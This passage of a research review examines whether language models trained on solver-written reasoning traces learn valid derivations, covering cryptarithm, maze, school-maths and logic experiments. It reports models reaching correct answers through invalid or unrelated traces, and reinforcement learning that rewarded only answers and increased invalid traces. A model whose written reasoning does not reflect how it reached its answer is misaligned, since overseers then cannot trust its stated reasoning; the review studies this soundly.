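The model then wrote "none matches" and dropped multiplication, the correct operation. When the solver writes this step, it stops the line at 6, records the match and keeps multiplication.

Patel checked 100 transcripts line by line. In the most common type of elimination line, the arithmetic was right every time and the verdict was right 34.9% of the time. Across all types, arithmetic was right on 97 to 100% of lines and verdicts on 16 to 57% (one of Patel's charts shows 51% instead of 57%). A search will almost always fail at this error rate. If a solution depends on five independent verdicts and each is right half the time, all five will be right about 3% of the time.

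These lines aren't valid because the conclusion contradicts the evidence beside it, as a reader can check by multiplying by 4. They are also poor evidence of how the model reached its verdict, since a correct reading of the list would not have led it to write "drop".

A model trained to imitate the solver's text token by token can easily learn this failure. In that text, "none matches" always follows a list in which nothing matched. A model could predict the phrase by comparing each product with the target, but it may be easier to use the list's length. If the solver stops its list whenever it finds a match, any list that reaches 9 must end in "none matches", so a model that learned this cue would predict the training text perfectly. When writing its own list, though, the model might continue past a match to 9 and then wrongly write "none matches". Patel didn't test for this cue, but the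 transcript fits it, because the model wrote "6*4 ends 4" and carried on to 9.

Researchers use the term *exposure bias* for the general problem that a model trains on correct text written by others but then has to continue its own. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) lists a similar drift among the main obstacles to learning from reasoning traces. The problem does not show up in the training loss. Patel's cryptarithm runs reached a loss of about 0.001 per token, but accuracy never rose above 0.07. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model trained on traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, for an arithmetic puzzle. The loss was stable, but the model's traces contained wrong sums and inconsistent states. Part of the fix was to train the model first on random but valid explorations, and the final model answered 71% of problems correctly.

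### Is the search really to blame?

Patel's most direct test was to include the key, which shows the digit each symbol stands for, in the prompt. Accuracy was 0.03 without the key, 0.048 with half of it and 0.571 with all of it. The last two figures correspond to 2 and 24 puzzles out of 42. The 0.03 probably comes from a larger, earlier test, since no whole number of puzzles out of 42 gives that figure. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

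The full key removes most of the search, but it also removes the ambiguity of some puzzles, so the test doesn't isolate search perfectly. Some search also remains, because the model still has to try possibilities to find out what each operator means. It does the same in the equation puzzles, where it scored 0.83. The cipher solver also eliminates candidates, and the model learned that procedure almost perfectly. The amount of search seems to matter more than whether there is any.

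Patel fine-tuned other models on the same rationales, and they did no better than Nemotron. On 100 puzzles each, Llama (3 billion parameters) and gpt-oss (21 billion) both scored 0.01, and Qwen (4 billion) scored 0.04. These results count against Patel's first suspicion, which was that Nemotron's architecture was the problem. Most of its layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, which could make it hard to keep track of a search.

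The paper's abstract misleadingly extends this finding to models of 671 billion parameters. The largest model that Patel fine-tuned was Nemotron, at 30 billion. Patel only prompted the two larger models, which have 120 and 671 billion parameters, with 20 puzzles each, so their results don't show how a large model would respond to fine-tuning. The 671-billion-parameter model solved one puzzle. The 120-billion-parameter model ran out of tokens on all 20, so its score of zero is little evidence of what it could do with a higher token limit.

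Reinforcement learning on cryptarithms didn't help, because the model almost never found a correct answer to reward. Self-training worked better on the bit puzzles, which the model could sometimes solve unaided. Models trained on several kinds of rationale that Patel had written, which stated the right rule without showing how to find it, scored around 0.05, slightly below the untrained model. Patel then used STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces. Accuracy rose from 0.526 to 0.656 and then 0.678, and the share of answers cut off by the token limit fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

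Patel's explanation is that a model can repeat a search it has carried out, whereas an author who knows the answer tends to skip the search. This is plausible, but the claim that every hand-written trace for the bit puzzles failed doesn't fit Patel's own training log, which includes two runs without STaR that scored 0.52 and 0.53.

### Memorising the hard part

The winning entry scored 0.92 overall, against a median of 0.85, by removing most of the search from the written-out steps. Its developers computed in advance which digits and operators fit each pattern of repeated symbols in an equation, and trained the model to memorize the results. They catalogued 4,205 patterns for cryptarithms.

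For example, if the operator in AB ? CC = CDD means addition and the numbers are read normally, only 89 + 11 = 100 fits. A model that has memorised such solutions recalls the few candidates for each equation instead of searching for them. It then starts with the equation that has the fewest candidates and, in its written steps, checks them against the other equations.

Patel's figures allow an estimate of how well this worked. An entry that matched Patel's solvers on the other seven puzzle types and failed every cryptarithm would score about 0.90. Cryptarithms make up 8.6% of the test, so reaching 0.92 would require solving about a quarter of them. The estimate is rough because a score on 500 problems is accurate only to a percentage point or two. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* confirms the catalogue and reports that the second- and third-placed entries also separated what the model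 memorised from what it worked out.

### A search that a model did learn

The bit puzzles provide the best evidence against Patel's general claim. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues entered the same competition with the same base model and trained it on solver-written traces full of backtracking (*Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery*, 2026). The trained model solved 96.13% of 1,602 bit puzzles, while their solver solved 98.63%.

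In these puzzles, each output bit depends on a few input bits at fixed distances from it. The solver guesses which positions matter, then lists what the examples show for each combination of values. Suppose it guesses two positions and finds these rows:

| Example row | First position | Second position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same inputs give different outputs, so these two positions can't be the whole rule. The solver records the collision, drops its latest guess and tries another position, so anyone reading the trace can see why the guess changed.

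Agnihotri and colleagues' model backtracked at least once on 279 puzzles and more than five times on 83. It was right 93.8% of the time on rules that combine three positions, while Patel's best model was right about 50% of the time on rules of similar complexity. Agnihotri and colleagues' traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, while Patel's synthetic traces for bit puzzles were at most 274 tokens long, too short to show much of a search.

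The two projects differ in more than trace length. Agnihotri and colleagues also made the model write each bit as a separate token, and they left the tables that check each guess out of the training loss. The competition allowed no outside program at test time, so the model presumably had to write those tables itself, and it is unclear how it learned to. Still, their result shows that a model of this size can learn to backtrack from solver-written text when the search is short enough to write out in full.

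It also limits how much we can conclude from Patel's negative result. Patel tried eleven designs on cryptarithms and none scored above 0.07. The test of 93 puzzles was large enough to rule out that any of them came close to the solver's 0.71. But one independent researcher designed all of them and tested them on one benchmark, with small adapters and a single training run for each setup. If Patel's had been the only work on the bit puzzles, 0.68 would have looked like the highest achievable score there too.

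### A verdict needs evidence on the page

These results suggest that every verdict in a written rationale should follow from evidence the trace has already shown. Patel calls such a verdict "witnessed" and one without evidence a "teleport". NVIDIA similarly advises developers to check whether each trace uses evidence already shown.

The reason for the rule lies in the training objective. Suppose a solver keeps or drops candidates by consulting a table that it never prints. Among lines that look alike up to the verdict, say 70% end in "drop" and 30% in "keep". The best a model can do on new examples is to give "drop" a probability of 0.7, which leaves an average loss of

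$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

on that word. More training can lower the loss on the training examples, but only if the model memorises them. In the competition, the model always wrote its most likely next token, so it would write "drop" every time and be wrong on 30% of the lines. The verdict has become a fixed part of the template, although it was supposed to be a slot.

An experiment on logical proofs fits this account. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models on proofs in which every step names its premises and the rule it applies. With reinforcement learning added, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from almost zero to 93.5% on one dataset. On another dataset with a much larger search space, accuracy depended on how the solver had ordered its steps. Models did poorly when the order relied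 on the exact distance to the goal, which the solver had access to but the text didn't include. They were more accurate when the solver had explored without using any estimate of that distance.

However, writing out the evidence is not enough. In the multiplication example, the matching digit was on the same line as the verdict. One of Patel's eleven designs restated the evidence in every elimination line, but it failed like the other ten.

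*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why a model might misuse evidence it can see. The first is that the evidence may be scattered across the trace. If a verdict depends on $k$ facts and the model retrieves each correctly with probability $r$, it retrieves all of them with probability $r^k$. With $r = 0.99$, that is 96% for 4 facts but 53% for 64. Listing the relevant facts right before the verdict largely solves this problem.

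The second reason is that the model may base its decision on how the search has gone so far instead of on the current state. Phua and colleagues trained very small models, with about 6 million parameters, on logic puzzles in which an outside program exposed any contradiction. The model only had to choose the next guess or backtrack. When they showed it identical states that it had reached by different routes, it chose the same action only 71% of the time. When they gave it only the puzzle and the current state, without the history, it solved 4.8% of the puzzles. A model trained on the same traces but unable to look back at earlier steps solved 93.4%.

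The traces for both models listed the relevant facts next to the verdict, so their wording can't explain the gap. The first model had learned other ways to predict the solver's next word, and nothing in its training discouraged them.

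## Do models trained on solver-written steps produce valid derivations?

Patel's cryptarithm model drew wrong conclusions from its own steps and then got wrong answers. A model can also write invalid steps and still get the right answer. Two studies measured how often this happens, using small models trained from scratch on solver-written traces that a program could check line by line. Models trained on correct traces mostly wrote valid traces on problems like those in their training data, but did so much less often on harder problems.

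Results conflict on whether the content of the training traces matters. Models trained on traces from other mazes learned to solve mazes about as well as models trained on matching traces, or better. In school mathematics, models trained on traces from other problems did worse than models trained without traces.

### Mazes with a written search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid of free cells and walls. The training traces came from the search algorithm A*, which keeps an *open list* of cells it has reached but not yet explored from, and a *closed list* of cells it has finished with. Each open cell $n$ has a score

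$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ estimates the moves still needed. The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A* always explores from an open cell with the lowest score, and it stops when that cell is the goal.

Suppose the start is (1,3), the goal is (2,5), and the only other free cells are (2,3), (1,4) and (1,5). "Create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. The numbers after "c" are $g$ and $h$.

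| Trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 1 3 c0 c3 | The start goes on the open list |
| close 1 3 c0 c3 | A* explores from the start |
| create 2 3 c1 c2, create 1 4 c1 c2 | It finds two neighbours |
| close 2 3 c1 c2 | The first is a dead end |
| close 1 4 c1 c2, create 1 5 c2 c1 | The second leads on |
| close 1 5 c2 c1, create 2 5 c3 c0 | The goal comes into reach |
| close 2 5 c3 c0 | A* closes the goal and stops |

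The model then writes the path: (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,5). This is about as rigid as a templated explanation can be, with two verbs and four slots.

The validity checker replays the trace while keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects malformed lines, lines that refer to a wall, new cells that aren't next to the one just closed, and attempts to close a cell that isn't open. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or one whose search leads to a different path from the one the model writes. A single error fails the whole trace, which can run to thousands of tokens. The path only has to be legal and reach the goal.

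Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with the Qwen architecture and about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights. Some models trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, and others on 500,000 mazes with walls scattered over 30 to 50% of the grid. For the *swapped* condition, they kept every maze and its correct path but shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each test set had 1,000 mazes. Kruskal and depth-first mazes are also loop-free, while drunkard's-walk mazes are open caves with loops.

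The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved, with one column for each combination of training mazes and traces. The figures in brackets are the percentage of correct paths that came with a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Scattered walls, correct traces | Scattered walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
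| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Scattered walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained without traces, and on familiar mazes most of their correct paths came with a valid search. But swapped traces helped just as much on Wilson mazes, and on scattered-wall mazes the model trained on them scored 33 percentage points higher than the correct-trace model. The table has no answer-only model for scattered-wall mazes, so we can't tell how much swapped traces added there.

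The swapped model's lead held up in a second run of the scattered-wall experiment with different starting weights. The published table puts that run's validity on scattered-wall mazes at 58.9% of correct paths, down from 81.1%. But the figure is slightly below the accuracy for all five kinds of maze, which suggests it's a share of all mazes. If so, validity was about 91% of correct paths.

Correct paths were less likely to have valid traces when the mazes were harder. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in the same range, it solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of the correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the correct paths had valid traces.

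Trace length also failed to reflect how much search A* needed on unfamiliar mazes. The rank correlation between the lengths of the Wilson model's traces and A*'s own was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on scattered-wall mazes. A* almost immediately solves grids with no walls around the start and goal, but the model solved 5 of 100 and often wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs.

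Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Accuracy dipped with the mixtures and recovered when every trace was swapped, so they argue that consistency matters more than meaning. A mixed set does make the task harder, because the model has no way to determine whether the trace it has just written is worth using.

### Rewarding only the path

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model had already been trained on. The reward depended only on the path, not on the trace. Every model became more accurate on its own kind of maze. The Wilson model trained on correct traces rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct paths that had valid traces stayed at about 98%. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5%.

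The scattered-wall model trained on correct traces improved in a more worrying way. The last two rows below follow from the published figures.

| On scattered-wall mazes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paths | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Valid traces among correct paths | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Correct path with a valid trace | 45.6% | 38.7% |
| Correct path with an invalid trace | 10.6% | 50.4% |

All of the improvement came from correct paths with invalid traces, and the number of valid derivations fell. Across the five test sets, the share of traces containing an attempt to close a cell that wasn't open rose from 18% to 40%.

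Like STaR, this kind of training reinforces any text that led to a correct answer, so Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect it to improve validity. This may also be why the two models behaved differently. Almost all of the Wilson model's correct paths already had valid traces, so the reward mostly reinforced valid searches, while the scattered-wall model started with far more invalid traces for the reward to reinforce.

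### School mathematics with a dependency graph

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced *iGSM*, a program that generates school-style word problems with their solutions, to test whether small models learn to reason or only memorise templates. Memorising is hardly possible because the medium-difficulty version has at least 7 billion solution patterns at its longest training length. A model the size of GPT-2 solved 99% of new problems, handled longer problems than it had trained on, and left out unnecessary steps. Ye and colleagues took this as evidence that the model reasons and plans.

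Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the training and compared the answers with the steps. One of their problems, slightly reworded, is: Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

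All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. So 21 + 18 is 16, not 39.

| Quantity | Depends on | Step in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee, w | nothing | w = 18 |
| Manatees per marsh, A | w | A = 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee, Q | A | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee, m | Q and w | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh, z | A and m | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

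The middle column is the problem's *dependency graph*. The last two quantities appear only in the question, so the model has to work out that a manatee's organs are its ilea plus its salivary glands. It also has to ignore the walruses. Each of the five quantities takes one operation, so this is a five-operation problem.

A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

1. *Every name it uses has an earlier definition.* Writing m = Q + w before defining Q would fail.
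2. *Each step uses exactly the inputs in the dependency graph.* Writing m = A + w would fail, even though A and Q are both 21.
3. *The arithmetic is right.* Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
4. *The trace ends with the quantity in the question.* Stopping at m would fail.

The checker doesn't check how a step combines its inputs, so a trace can pass and still give the wrong answer. In one example, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. Valid traces with wrong answers were rare, though, at 109 of 4,096 on the hardest problems.

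Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The traces used fixed wording, and the training data contained no invalid or unnecessary steps.

### Right answers after broken derivations

The model trained on valid traces correctly answered 58.0% of problems with 23 operations. Of those correct answers, 31.6% had invalid traces, compared with 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations.

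| Out of 4,096 problems each | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid traces | 49 (1%) | 810 (20%) | 2,361 (58%) |
| Invalid traces that led to a correct answer | 20 of 49 (41%) | 256 of 810 (32%) | 750 of 2,361 (32%) |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

About a third of the broken derivations reached the right answer at both 20 and 23 operations, but the number of broken derivations differed. Even on the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces led to the correct answer.

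None of the 750 invalid traces that reached correct answers at 23 operations contained an arithmetic error. In 384 of them (51%), every symbol was also defined, and the fault showed only when the trace was compared with the problem. In a similar example, the problem set one quantity at 7 more than the number of organs in an owl, but the model added 7 to the number of *cells* in an owl. Both numbers were 0, so the answer was still right. Most of the other 366 traces didn't parse, for instance because they used a symbol that the model had never defined.

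Coincidences of this kind are unusually common in iGSM because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero removes any earlier error. Of the 377 traces at 23 operations whose main fault was a wrong input, 234 still reached the right answer because the wrong input had the right value or the step gave the right result anyway. Another 119 did so because a later step multiplied the error by zero. With ordinary numbers, many of these mistakes would have produced wrong answers. The check is also strict, and it fails some traces that have the right number under the wrong name.

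Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced a more extreme case in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. In the opposite order, APPLE becomes PPLEA and then CCYRN, so only the intermediate step differs. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong.

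The opposite failure appeared when Zhao and colleagues asked the models to apply the alphabet shift twice, a combination missing from training. The models wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models followed the most similar pattern from training, an alphabet shift followed by a move of the first letter.

The 31.6% figure also depends on how well the model has learned the task. Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if its trace was also valid, and their model scored 76.8% on 23-operation problems. Puduppully and colleagues' model scored 39.7% by the same standard. At most 23.2% of the correct final answers from Ye and colleagues' model could therefore have had invalid traces, and only if all its final answers were correct. Doubling the training did little to close the gap between the two models.

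### Swapped, scrambled and missing traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models without traces, with traces from other problems, and with partly scrambled traces. To scramble a trace, they shuffled together all the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of its sentences, making that part unreadable, and left the rest intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

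| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model's 81.7% is less impressive than it looks, because almost half of the problems in that test needed four operations or fewer, and the model with no trace solved all of those too. Overall, the swapped model did slightly worse than the model with no trace. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made almost no difference.

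The swapped model responded to a question about a shark's bones by writing about canned peas, but still gave the right number. The text didn't contain the calculation that produced it. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that an invalid trace doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. They also didn't measure whether the traces were faithful.

The result for shuffled traces is more surprising. The model trained with 10% of the sentences shuffled wrote no valid traces, but its accuracy matched that of the model trained on valid traces. Its accuracy was 2 points higher at 23 operations, but two runs with valid traces differed by 10 points, so the 2-point difference means little. The shuffled block corrupts about a fifth of the tokens in a typical trace, because it is made up of whole sentences.

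In one example, the model trained with 30% shuffling began with a jumble of names, symbols and numbers. It then wrote ordinary steps using B = 13 and K = 22, the correct values of two quantities defined somewhere in the jumble. In another example, the model took the wrong value from the jumble, and the error carried through to the answer.

A shuffled trace is almost illegible but still instance-aligned, because it contains the right facts about the right problem, while a swapped trace is readable but contains none of those facts. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) reports a similar contrast in arithmetic traces. Models tolerated a lot of local corruption, but errors that carried through into later steps harmed them much more.

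### Do short solutions show planning?

When a model leaves out the walruses in the manatee problem, it seems to have worked out what the question requires before it starts writing. Ye and colleagues drew this conclusion from their models' short solutions. But all the training solutions were short, so Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, this model calculated an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unnecessary quantities. 40.2% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after training on short solutions, and 38% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to leave out.

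These longer solutions also seemed to help with hard problems, an effect Puduppully and colleagues don't discuss. Two models trained on them scored 68.7% and 67.0% at 23 operations, compared with 47.3% to 58.5% for three models trained on short solutions. The two models did worse at 15 operations. One likely reason for the gain at 23 operations is that calculating everything gives the model practice with longer traces.

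Every training question asks for a quantity that nothing else depends on, like the organs in the marsh. A model that always continued to the end of the dependency graph would therefore appear to select only the steps the question needs. In another test, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, such as the manatee's salivary glands. A solution should then stop after the third step, but the model sometimes continued to the organs in the marsh.

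Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities computed were intermediate steps toward the original question's answer, compared with 18% to 28% of the unnecessary quantities available.

More than 90% of correct iGSM solutions still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed, so Puduppully and colleagues go too far in concluding that short solutions are a property of how the questions are posed. Their results do show that the model relies on a habit learned in training, and that short solutions alone are weak evidence of planning.

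Ye and colleagues had better evidence from inside the model. Before the model wrote anything, a probe was 95 to 100% accurate at telling whether a quantity was necessary on medium-difficulty problems. When they changed the questions, the model sometimes calculated unnecessary quantities, and the probe had classed these as necessary more than half the time. The model seems to plan its solution, but sometimes for the wrong question.

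### Why the two studies disagree

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what makes each kind of problem hard. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout on the same grid, while a harder iGSM problem needs more calculations in a row. A language model can do only a limited number of successive calculations before it writes a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. A longer computation has to go through the written text.

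The iGSM results fit this explanation well. Without a trace, the model solved 98% of five-operation problems, 58% of ten-operation problems and 25% of fifteen-operation problems. When a problem was too long to solve internally, the model needed a trace with correct intermediate results, which an unrelated trace about canned peas didn't provide.

It's less clear why mazes should be different, since a path can have many moves. Part of the reason may be that the model writes a path one cell at a time, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. Each cell is an intermediate result for the next, so a maze model can work step by step in its answer even if its trace is useless.

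The model trained without traces also wrote its paths one cell at a time, but it solved only 10% of Wilson mazes, so swapped traces must have added something. Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest that a trace works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not a person can understand the trace. This describes the effect but doesn't explain why it happens.

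A more ordinary possibility is that a model still learns about grids from a swapped trace. Every trace contains a lot of correct information about which cells are adjacent and how far they are from a goal, and a model with random starting weights has to learn all of this from its training data. Nobody has tested this directly, but one of Valmeekam and colleagues' own experiments supports it. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English.

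| Qwen3-8B trained on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Swapped traces still led to much higher accuracy than no fine-tuning, so Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models. But correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and training on paths alone did at least as well as swapped traces on every kind except scattered walls, where both almost always failed. The advantage of swapped traces in the small models may therefore be specific to models trained from scratch, so corrupted explanations need separate tests in pretrained models.

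The length of the traces probably matters too. A* traces can run to thousands of tokens, and a model has to keep track of the whole search without error. Across the five test sets, 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct traces had formatting errors, compared with 10% for the swapped model. The figures for the scattered-wall models were 31% and 4%. The task is easier for a swapped model because it can write any plausible search.

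Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that long traces can hurt when models judge whether statements in logic are true. They fine-tuned pretrained models to answer either directly or after writing a proof. Models that wrote proofs usually did better than those that answered directly on varied problems with fairly short proofs. On a narrow set of problems with very long proofs, they did up to 50 percentage points worse, largely because they often failed to finish. Traces in iGSM are long enough to be necessary but short enough for a model to complete, which favours valid traces.

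The swapping experiment also can't show whether a model trained on correct traces uses them. Swapped traces never help predict the path, so the model learns to find it without them. Its high accuracy proves that this is possible, but a model trained on correct traces could instead learn to derive the path from the trace, because there the path follows directly from it.

There is some evidence that a model's answer occasionally doesn't match the derivation before it, even when the derivation is valid. Across the five test sets, 8% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct traces contained an error-free search that found a path to the goal, followed by a different path as the answer.

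## Do pretrained language models learn from an explanation's content or its form?

Most of the maze and school-mathematics models started from random weights, whereas a pretrained model has already learned a good deal of arithmetic and common sense. Fine-tuning it on explanations could teach it new content, or only a way of writing that makes better use of what it learned in pretraining. To find out which, researchers damage the explanations and measure how much of the improvement remains. Scattered mistakes reduce the improvement only slightly, but errors throughout an explanation, or steps that don't follow from one another, can eliminate it.

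### The control conditions

Suppose the courier fine-tunes a pretrained model on the reasons for each charge, followed by the verdict. A researcher could replace the reasons for Brandt's 7 kg parcel in five ways.

| Control | Text before "so the surcharge applies" | What it would mean if accuracy held up |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | (nothing) | Explanations don't improve the verdicts |
| Random words, equal length | copper violin beneath Tuesday orchard … | Extra text helps, whatever it contains |
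| Shuffled words | than 5 kg limit The 7 more is parcel 5 weighs is The kg 7 | The relevant words help without any reasoning |
| Wrong content, right structure | The parcel weighs 3 kg. The limit is 9 kg. 3 is more than 9 | The model learns the form and supplies the facts itself |
| Right content, broken structure | 7 is more than 5. The limit is 5 kg. The parcel weighs 7 kg | The facts help, but not the way they build on each other |

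Random words could help simply by giving the model more computation before it answers. They also give it more to learn than the verdicts, which may stop it from memorising the verdicts. The swapped traces in the maze and iGSM experiments are another kind of wrong content.

The results are rarely all or nothing, so it helps to calculate how much of the gain survives:

$$\text{share of the gain kept}=\frac{\text{accuracy with damaged explanations}-\text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy with intact explanations}-\text{accuracy without}}$$

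If accuracy is 50% without explanations, 60% with intact ones and 58% with damaged ones, the damaged explanations keep 80% of the gain. Papers often divide 58 by 60 instead and report 97%, which makes almost any damage look harmless.

### Random and shuffled words

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small models on three sets of commonsense questions, with rationales from a larger model. They placed the rationale before or after the answer, and in some runs they shuffled the rationale's words. Without rationales, accuracy averaged 64.9% across the models and question sets.

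| Rationale | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled | 32.7% | 72.0% |

Shuffled rationales placed after the answer kept 86% of the gain. Because the model writes its answer first, it can't use the rationale to reach it, so these rationales must have helped during training, perhaps by linking each question to relevant words. Wadhwa and colleagues picked a few key words from each rationale by their influence on the answer, and these worked about as well as the whole text.

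Accuracy fell sharply when the shuffled explanation came before the answer. This doesn't prove that the models needed coherent reasoning, because they also had to write the shuffled text themselves before they could answer. On questions with two options, all three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were probably often failing to give an answer at all.

In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on five-point scales for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance. Other language models supplied the ratings and explanations for 10,000 training conversations. For naturalness, Shah and colleagues also tried replacing the explanations with several kinds of random words. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted ratings, averaged over seven test sets.

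| Text that accompanied each rating in training | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | – |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 6% |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 | 14% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 | 16% |
| Coherent explanations | 0.0124 | 31% |

Random words from explanations of the same rating produced about half the improvement of coherent explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that random words act as regularisation, noise that keeps a model from overfitting. Noise can't fully explain the improvement, because random dictionary words are just as noisy but helped least, and on several test sets did no better than ratings alone. Words from real explanations also carry information about the task, and words from explanations of the same rating carry information about the rating.

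It is harder to tell why coherent explanations did best, because they differ from random words in grammar and order as well as content, and Shah and colleagues didn't test fluent explanations of the wrong conversation. Some other results suggest that detailed reasons weren't essential. The first 25 to 50 words of an explanation, which usually include an overall judgement, gave most of the benefit. Explanations of the rater's confidence worked about as well as explanations of the rating.

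Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested fluent but mismatched explanations in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, though only as examples in prompts. Models were partly robust to the mismatch, so matching each explanation to its example seems to account for only some of the benefit of explanations.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Researchers can damage the facts and the structure separately in longer traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 long mathematical traces from another model, QwQ, then repeated the training with damaged traces. They concluded, as their subtitle puts it, that "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

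| Training traces | Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 54.2% | – |
| Intact | 66.3% | 100% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | none |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | none |

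(Li and colleagues give 56.7% for the model before fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

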